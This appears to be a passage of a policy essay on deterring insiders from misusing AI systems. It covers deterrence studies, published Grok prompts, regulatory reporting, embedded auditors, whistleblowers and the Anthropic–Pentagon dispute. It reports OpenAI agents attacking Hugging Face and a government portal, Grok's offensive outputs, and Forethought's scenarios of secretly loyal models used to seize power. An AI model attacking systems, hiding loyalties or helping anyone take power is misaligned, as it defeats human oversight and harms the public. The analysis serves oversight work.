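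Nearly all this research also relies on what people say about themselves. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an appendix to a journal article, lists 53 studies published between 2000 and 2022, of which 49 used only self-reported data. An employee who says they are "very unlikely" to break a rule may be honest, or may be cautious about who will read the answer. Employees who already follow the rules may also be more likely to believe that the company punishes offenders, in which case the belief doesn't cause the behaviour.

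Only one of the 53 studies examined whether the effect lasts. It used an organisation's own records and found that after people were punished for breaking the policy, both they and their unpunished colleagues behaved differently until the data ended three months later. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the change.

Some findings are a problem for anyone designing controls for administrators. Monitoring and training deterred computer-savvy employees less, which matters here because most of the agency's 12 administrators are engineers. Threats of punishment had no significant effect on abuse committed in reaction to something the employer had done. In one survey, monitoring was associated with more computer abuse. People may resent being watched, or employers may monitor more closely where abuse is common, and one survey isn't enough to tell which.

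*Going Beyond Deterrence* argues that security efforts built on deterrence and sanctions have yet to deal effectively with insider abuse, and links nearly a third to a half of major breaches to insiders. The abuse that remains shows that organisations can't rely on deterrence alone, but it doesn't show that deterrence fails, because nobody knows how much abuse there would be without it.

### The hospital warning trial

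*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports an experiment that measured people's behaviour rather than what they said. In the first seven months of 2018, the monitoring system at a large American academic hospital flagged 444 staff for opening patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

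| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The warning was associated with a 95 per cent reduction in the share of people who reoffended. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warned staff were responding to learning that they had been noticed and to whatever punishment they imagined. This fits Nagin's view that the prospect of being caught matters most.

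The paper is short, and it calls the trial nonrandomised but also says that the hospital chose the recipients at random. Its description of the statistics includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. One of its three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patients' records. None of this would easily explain a gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but a second hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact figure.

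The trial supports a narrower conclusion about administrators than the headline number suggests. Everyone in it had already offended once, so it can't show whether the prospect of a warning prevents a first offence, which may be the one that matters to a former partner whose address an administrator has looked up. Almost all the repeat violations concerned the same patient as before. Many of these staff may have been following the health of a relative or colleague, and some may not have known that this was forbidden. A reminder of the rule might stop them without frightening them, but someone who sells profiles for €50,000 already knows the rule. Staff could also have asked a colleague to look instead, and the hospital's figures would probably not connect that to them.

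The method is cheap enough for the agency to try anyway. Software could email an administrator on the evening of any flagged change, asking which case the change belonged to. Most flags are false alarms, so the email should not sound like an accusation. If the auditor suspects something serious, such as the sale of records, it would be better not to send the email, because it would prompt the offender to start hiding evidence.

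### People whom the calculation misses

*Explanations of Insider Deviant Behavior in Information Security* counts 46 theories of why insiders break security rules, and deterrence is only one of them. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge researchers to examine its assumptions more closely. Some people don't weigh gains against losses, and others estimate them in ways that leave the agency little scope to deter them.

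People who don't know that anyone is watching act as if they had no chance of being caught. The hospital's system recorded all 326 repeat violations by staff who got no email, but recording alone did not prevent them. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the agency can tell its administrators what it logs and how often somebody reads the logs.

Someone who expects to leave soon has less to lose from being caught. If a contractor's last day is in two weeks, dismissal is hardly a threat, and S might fall from €450,000 to €50,000, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 50 per cent. The agency could take away a leaver's administrative control as soon as either side gives notice, and review their recent changes before the last day, while it can still ask them questions. Prosecution remains possible afterwards, but only for misuse that is also a crime.

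Coercion changes the comparison, because refusing to misuse the system now carries a penalty too. Suppose the head of digital services orders an engineer to exempt an account and threatens to sack anyone who refuses. Refusing costs the engineer €450,000 for certain, while obeying costs the same amount only if the agency finds out and punishes the engineer. Obeying is the better choice unless that punishment is certain, so more auditing would hardly help. The engineer needs a way to refuse safely, such as a confidential line to the auditor and protection from dismissal. A blackmailer's victim is in a similar position, though the agency can do less about what the blackmailer threatens.

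People who act from conviction may value the act more than they fear any penalty. An engineer who believes that the agency cheats claimants out of hardship payments might instruct the assistant to recommend the payments to everyone, and might welcome the exposure of a public trial. Detection would still help the agency reverse the edit, but the agency can't count on it to deter the engineer.

Finally, a single act can put the offender beyond punishment. Someone might use administrative control to take over the accounts of the people who investigate misuse or, in the extreme case that worries Forethought, to seize political power. A leader who already controls the punishment is beyond it from the start. Other offenders can be punished only if they fail. If such attempts succeed 95 per cent of the time, at most 5 per cent can end in punishment, which is below the 10 per cent threshold even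 with a perfect log and an incorruptible auditor. The gain is also likely to be far more than €50,000. The agency therefore has to block these acts beforehand, for example by requiring a split key to appoint administrators.

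## Showing constraint changes to people outside the organisation

A log deters an administrator only if someone who doesn't depend on that administrator can read and act on it. The agency's internal auditor is independent enough to check a junior engineer, but would find it harder to accuse the head of digital services. If the whole leadership wanted to hide a change, there might be no one inside the agency who would object.

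Suppose the internal auditor notices 80 per cent of the head's abusive changes but dares to report only one in 20 of those. The chance of punishment is then 4 per cent, below the 10 per cent needed to deter someone who stands to gain €50,000 and lose €450,000. If an outside auditor also read the log, noticed 40 per cent of abusive changes and acted on half of those, the combined chance would rise to about 23 per cent, with most of the deterrence coming from the outside auditor despite noticing fewer abuses.

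The outsider has to be able to read the log's entries. A witness who holds only the log's hashes can prove that somebody altered it, but can't tell whether an exemption was proper. The possible readers differ in what they see and how they can act on it.

| Audience | What they see | How soon | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whatever the organisation publishes, such as a system prompt | Within minutes if publication is automatic, otherwise perhaps never | Test the system, complain, stop using it |
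| Regulators | Regular reports, serious incidents and documents they demand | Days to months | Investigate, fine, sue |
| Outside auditors | Internal records within an agreed scope | Weeks to months | Publish findings, often with redactions |
| Customers | Version numbers, notices and sometimes logs | Depends on the contract | Ask questions, refuse a new version, leave |
| The press | Published material and leaks | A day to several years | Publish, but not compel an answer |

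### The public and xAI's published prompts

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI began publishing the chatbot's system prompts on GitHub. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts there for systems including Grok 3, Grok 4 and the Grok bot on X. Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

Outsiders noticed a later change in Grok's public instructions. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. PolitiFact notes that The Verge reported the edit. By 8 July, Fortune (2025) had quoted Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, on how such an edit can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour. Readers could see the new wording within a day or two, without waiting for a leak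 or an announcement.

That same week Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and many people blamed the published lines. But when xAI explained the incident, it quoted a different instruction, telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for that text and couldn't find it. According to xAI, the cause was obsolete code, active for 16 hours, in a part of the system that ran before the bot. Anyone who relied on the repository would have seen an incomplete set of instructions while the worst posts appeared.

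Willison concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. The company did use the repository again on 15 July, when it changed Grok 4's prompt to fix two faults and shared the details (Willison, 2025).

xAI later stopped updating the published prompts. In September 2026, its GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of their last update, although the company had updated several of its other projects that August and September. Grok's instructions very probably changed during those ten months. By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts obtained by outsiders, included one for a newer model, Grok 4.2. xAI's GitHub page also showed 66 open issues and 27 proposed edits from the public, so people were still using the comment facility that xAI had promised. Willison (2026) described Anthropic as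 the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems.

Even an outdated file can be useful. In January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quoted the published safety instructions, which told the chatbot not to assume the worst about such requests. The instructions were two months old, so critics could show what xAI had once told Grok but not whether those instructions still applied.

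#### What a published prompt leaves out

A prompt is only one layer of constraint. If xAI had loosened a filter, Grok's published prompt would have looked the same. When PBS asked the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn how the images had got past Grok's safeguards, she replied that she couldn't see the internal safety systems.

A published prompt also doesn't show how the model was trained. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. The Decoder pointed out that the published prompt contained no such instruction and asked for sources representing all sides. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. That may well be right, but a company could deliberately train a model to do the same thing and publish an identical prompt.

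Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing the system's answers. The Decoder describes a New York Times analysis that compared Grok's replies before and after several prompt changes. On 8 July, Grok's answer to a question about the number of genders was that there were potentially infinite genders. By 11 July, after new instructions, its answer was only two. Such a test can reveal a change made at any layer, provided the change affects the account used for testing.

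Neither method would therefore reveal an exemption for chosen users. Technical proof of which software is running, like Apple's, could help only if it also covered the list of exemptions.

The agency could automatically publish its standing instructions along with every earlier version, and claimants' advisers would soon notice if a line about hardship payments had been deleted. It can't publish the names of people with filter exemptions, because that would identify fraud investigators, but it can publish the number of exemptions each month. If there were 40 investigators and 90 exempt accounts, somebody would ask why the other 50 were exempt.

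### What regulators receive

Three sets of rules now require AI developers to tell governments something about the models they use internally.

| Rules | Date | What developers report about internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
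| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the duties it supports have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | How they have used each model and expect to use it, and how they secure it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The European code is the only one of the three that expressly requires protection against insider threats, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use. The American laws require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and then do what they described, but they set no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer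 could comply by following a weak one.

These rules are also meant for disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm from an employee using a helpful-only model to spy on a former partner would be far below that threshold. A flag left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for eleven months, and even that would probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident" in California, because the definition depends mainly on actual harm or on a model deceiving its developer. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report anyway.

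California exempts these internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law, so for most purposes the regulator is their only reader. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents.

A regulator can demand more than a company volunteers, but may not get it quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state complains that it had received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with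 the state. No court has tested the allegations. The state wants more than any other audience could obtain. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California is seeking an order that makes OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them.

The suit also concerns constraints that people removed on purpose. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI omits or removes safeguards when it tests and trains models, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have helped much. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, similarly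 objected that the company took "way too long to inform the Government" (quoted in Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

### A reporting template and its confidential annex

Because the laws leave so much to the developer, Delaney and colleagues recommended a standard report in April 2026 that would satisfy all three laws. On insiders, they deliberately asked for more than companies now provide.

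A developer would report on any internal system riskier than everything it has released. A helpful-only version of a model already on sale would count as such a system. The report would also give the number of insiders with each kind of access, including access to helpful-only models, describe how the developer monitors them, and list security breaches and what the developer did about them.

The report would come every three months. The developer would have to update it within 14 days if an incident or a new model undermined the argument that its internal use was safe. It would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out. Explaining omissions is especially useful because a missing figure could otherwise mean that the risk is trivial, that nobody measured it or that the result was embarrassing.

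The agency's one-page version might record 12 administrators, 30 exemptions granted, 50 high-risk changes reviewed, nine of 12 planted changes caught by the review, and one case of misuse. A regulator could compare those figures with last quarter's or another agency's.

The material on insiders would go in the confidential annex, because details of vetting, access rules and monitoring could show a malicious employee where the gaps are. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests.

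The danger is real, but a dishonest insider often knows these details already, while customers and the public don't. Secrecy also protects companies with poor controls, and it makes oversight depend on a regulator with enough skilled staff to question what it reads. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of reporting depends on that capacity. Openness also helps to deter misuse, because checks deter staff only if they know about them.

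The annex probably covers too much. An organisation can safely publish how many people have access to a helpful-only model and the rate at which it checks changes at random, because an offender can't use either figure to work out which change will escape checking. Flagging rules, the names of people with access and gaps that are still open belong in the annex. The organisation can publish a gap once it has closed it. Anthropic has already gone further than the template by publishing its AI supervisor's coverage and some of the gaps in it.

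### Auditors inside the company

Some outsiders can now read internal information that the public can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, was getting access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

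METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

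This arrangement is still better than a confidential annex that only a regulator reads. For a review in March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and publicly assessed whether the redactions in the published version were justified. The same method would work for insider safeguards. An auditor could confirm that the company had withheld a flagging rule rather than a number that would embarrass it.

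OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on tighter terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, will have six people there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. (Mowshowitz is the commentator who writes as thezvi.)

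Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This would seriously hamper Apollo in a case of authorised misuse, because if an executive had an engineer make the change, the engineer's account may be the only evidence of who gave the order.

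These projects mainly investigate whether models misbehave and whether the company's monitors would notice, rather than what staff do. An auditor with access to the monitoring records might come across an employee's misuse, but nobody has asked these assessors to check, for example, whether each filter exemption had a proper reason. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own assessors, and a company can decline to renew the contract of an auditor it finds inconvenient. The agency would do better to have the national audit office choose the auditor, and to let that auditor interview administrators in private.

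### Customers and suppliers

The agency is also a customer of the developer, whose staff can change the assistant's filters without any action by the agency's administrators. The agency sees a new version number, which doesn't show whether a constraint has become weaker. Cloud companies already tell customers more about access to their data. Google's Access Transparency service, for instance, gives business customers a log of each time Google's staff access their content, with the reason. The agency could ask for a similar log of every change to its filters, and for the right to refuse a change that loosens one. It has more influence than a member of the public because it pays the developer and can switch to a competitor, though moving 400 caseworkers might take months.

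It is harder for a supplier to see what its customers are doing, because a supplier that promises not to look at their data may not know when they misuse its product. Microsoft was in this position in August 2025, when The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

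Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its AI or cloud services to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report it ordered a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including accounts and emails, without opening the customer's files. These records supported parts of the story, such as the use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith credited the reporting, because the journalists had sources that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from consulting.

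The press therefore saw the alleged misuse first, but the supplier was the one that could act on it. The supplier withdrew the service seven weeks after the story was published, and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of publication. Withdrawing the service could stop further use, but couldn't undo the collection or prevent the customer from going to another supplier.

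Microsoft's records suggest that a supplier can notice trouble without reading private content, because it can still see the volume of storage, the types of service and the number of exemptions. The developer of the agency's assistant could see that 90 accounts were exempt and ask for an explanation without opening any caseworker's conversations. But the number of exemptions would not help the developer notice that an administrator had granted a single one to profile a former partner.

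Journalists depend on sources and on the organisation's wish to protect its reputation, because they cannot punish a company for refusing to answer, as a court can when a company ignores a subpoena. When Fortune (2026) asked xAI about Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, it received an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and could only report that xAI had not answered.

### People who report misuse

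Most outsiders learn about hidden changes from someone inside. SB 53 has given some of these insiders legal protection since January 2026. The developers it covers may not punish employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection is limited to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and to reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

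The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who told METR about an improper exemption would have to rely on the company's permission or on some other law.

European Union law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of data protection law and, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. One of the agency's engineers could report the profiling of a former partner internally or directly to the data protection authority. The law protects people who go to the press in fewer circumstances, such as when the authority has taken no appropriate action within three months or when the danger is imminent.

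#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain such employees' position can be. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

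OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it describes a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published, and says it dismisses nobody for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

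The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had shared a safety proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and says that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that the proposal contained no company secrets. OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of leaking details of its model designs to the press, which he denies.

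OpenAI told Wang she was losing her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked almost a year earlier to have her access removed, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The company's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI had not approved this, and Korbak calls it a basic security practice. Nobody can use the deleted messages to prove a leak or to clear the researchers' names. A company may also have good legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees, so its silence doesn't show whether its evidence is strong or weak.

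The dismissals can discourage reporting whatever the reason for them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Suppose five people at the agency notice an improper exemption and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 83 per cent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 23 per cent, even though the log is unchanged.

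Clear rules would help both the company and its staff. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* treats this request as an early test of the company's intentions. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model designs. The agency could adopt a similar written rule. Any administrator could show any log entry to the internal auditor, the national audit office or the data protection authority without asking permission, through a channel that keeps its own record. Administrators would have to remove claimants' names before showing an entry to anyone else.

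## When misuse is visible and nobody stops it

Misuse can continue even when everyone can see it, if the person responsible controls the reviewers, the punishment or the law. Suppose the minister in charge of the agency wants to know who is organising protests against benefit cuts, and orders the head of digital services to exempt a new team from the profiling filter. The log records every exemption accurately, and the internal auditor reports them to the board. But the minister appoints the board, and it takes no action. The log makes detection certain, but it doesn't deter the misuse because there is almost no chance of punishment.

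### Executives and heads of state as insiders

Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is largely about people in the minister's position. It treats senior executives as the most serious insider threat at an AI developer, because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them. Outside the developers, its main concern is heads of state and military officials.

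The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, so its worst cases are far bigger than spying on protesters, but the basic problem is the same. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk. A leader whose AI systems do the work, and obey only the leader, no longer has to persuade anyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a leader could have a model trained to pass every test while secretly serving the leader, or could keep the most powerful capabilities from everyone else.

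Replacing officials with AI may make it less likely that anyone refuses an improper order, even if the AI is as likely to refuse as each official was. Suppose an order needs ten officials, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 89 per cent. Ten copies of the same AI model will mostly give the same answer, so with them the chance stays near 20 per cent. With three models that different companies built independently, it would be about 49 per cent. Forethought wants governments to use several AI providers when they develop military systems, mainly to make secret loyalties harder to plant. The higher chance of a refusal is another reason to do so.

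Forethought's other proposals apply familiar safeguards to the people at the top:

- Anyone who uses a helpful-only model does so through an interface that logs and monitors them, or needs several people's permission.
- Different teams control different stages of a model's development, even after AI can do most of the work, and several people review the code.
- The developer takes a fingerprint of the finished weights, stores it in several safe places and checks regularly that it still matches.
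- A designated team tries to obtain a helpful-only model and to plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible.
- Outside auditors, government safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature get access to the most powerful capabilities.

The last proposal conflicts with the usual advice to give a dangerous capability to as few people as possible, since each new holder might leak or misuse it. Forethought acknowledges this risk but thinks a single holder is the worst arrangement, because nobody else could match what that person did with the capability.

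### Whether removable safeguards still help

A leader with the power to demand an AI model without safeguards can often get the rule against such models repealed too. Forethought concedes this, but still expects safeguards to prevent many attempts at misuse, even if they can be removed.

One reason is that many leaders may be opportunists, who would misuse a system if it were easy but wouldn't work to make it easy. Suppose that ten ministers out of 100 would order the profiling if it took a single phone call, but only two would if they first had to get the board to abolish the approval rule. The rule then prevents eight cases out of ten, although any of the ten ministers could have had it removed. The hospital's warning emails suggest that a lot of petty misuse is opportunistic, but they are weak evidence about people who want political power, who may plan for years. A safeguard can also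 disappear for an innocent reason, such as a budget cut, and an opportunist can then take advantage of its absence.

A leader who removes a safeguard also has to justify doing so. Forethought therefore wants safeguards that barely slow anyone down. If friction on the agency's high-risk changes takes only 17 hours a year, a minister can hardly blame it for a backlog of claims. But a leader can also let a safeguard lapse without announcing it, much as xAI's published prompts fell out of date. The agency could guard against this by having the national audit office publish a notice whenever the log's daily root fails to arrive.

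Forethought's remaining hope is that other powerful people will resist. Ending a reporting rule hurts the people who relied on the reports, which gives them a reason to resist. A government also can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Leaders might even agree on limits in advance, since none of them knows who will later be in a position to seize power.

Resistance is the most important safeguard because it could stop even a determined leader, but it is also the least dependable. Each person who resists suffers for it immediately, while everyone shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. The leader can prolong the wait by punishing whoever goes first.

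### How visible misuse becomes accepted

Organisations usually come to accept misuse gradually. Suppose the agency's rule allows exemptions only for fraud investigators. During a busy winter, an administrator uses the emergency override to exempt three debt collectors for a month. Nothing bad happens, so managers renew the exemptions. A year later 40 debt collectors have them, and new staff assume that this is how the agency works. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this drift the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the rocket seals because earlier flights had returned safely.

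Definitions can stretch in the same way, so that "fraud" comes to include a risk of fraud, and then contact with somebody who poses that risk. A busy reviewer compares each request with last month's, which looks much the same, rather than with the original rule. A good log can make this worse, because every approved entry becomes a precedent for the next. The FBI's overlooked filter was used without approval or a record because the system didn't define its use as a search.

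Finally, someone with enough authority can change the rule. The minister signs a regulation that adds "threats to public order" to the permitted reasons for profiling. From then on, the team can cite a valid regulation in every log entry, and an auditor who compares the exemptions with the rules finds nothing wrong. Recorded misuse falls to zero, although the team is still profiling the same protesters. In one of Forethought's scenarios, something similar happens on a national scale. A popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, allow the deployment.

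Whoever grants a power and sets its purpose also decides what counts as misuse, so the definition gives no protection when that person benefits. But the agency can't freeze its rules, because some changes are proper. For example, Parliament might hear the evidence and conclude that debt collectors do need profiles.

The agency needs a rule for how its rules can be changed. Any new purpose should require approval from people who neither use the power nor answer to those who use it. The change should apply only to future exemptions and expire unless the same people renew it. The auditor could also keep counting how many exemptions would have broken the old rule. If 70 of this year's 100 exemptions would have been violations three years ago, the public can at least see how far the agency has moved from its earlier standard.

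### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly over who decides how a government may use an AI model. They disagreed about what the department could do in future, not about a proven case of misuse.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), were looser than those for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

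These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or direct view of how the department used the model. The government version of Claude included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't intervene. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from an official, a contractor or the press.

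In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said he could use to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

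#### The two cases

The government argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

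According to the local news site WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either prohibited use: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

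If every form of mass surveillance is already illegal, keeping the limit would barely have constrained the department. If some forms are legal, "all lawful uses" permits surveillance that the limit forbade. Parnell's assurance doesn't settle this, because the two sides may mean different things by surveillance and a later secretary could have other plans. But Anthropic's executives are unelected, and if they grant exceptions by phone, they are deciding public matters privately. A law on these two uses would be better than a contract, because Congress answers to voters and the department couldn't avoid the law by changing suppliers.

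#### The measures and the rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The morning after he signed the designation, the department was still negotiating, and Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

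Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the designation need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
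| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers had by then largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down such a model. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but wrote that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

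The judges in Washington were applying a broader law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the case depended on what Anthropic does, not why. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that they considered it enough that Claude's training could constrain the department's operations, even if Anthropic had no further access to the model. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular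 overreach" at the hearing in May.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department can keep Anthropic's products out of defence work unless the company wins. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

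#### What the resistance achieved

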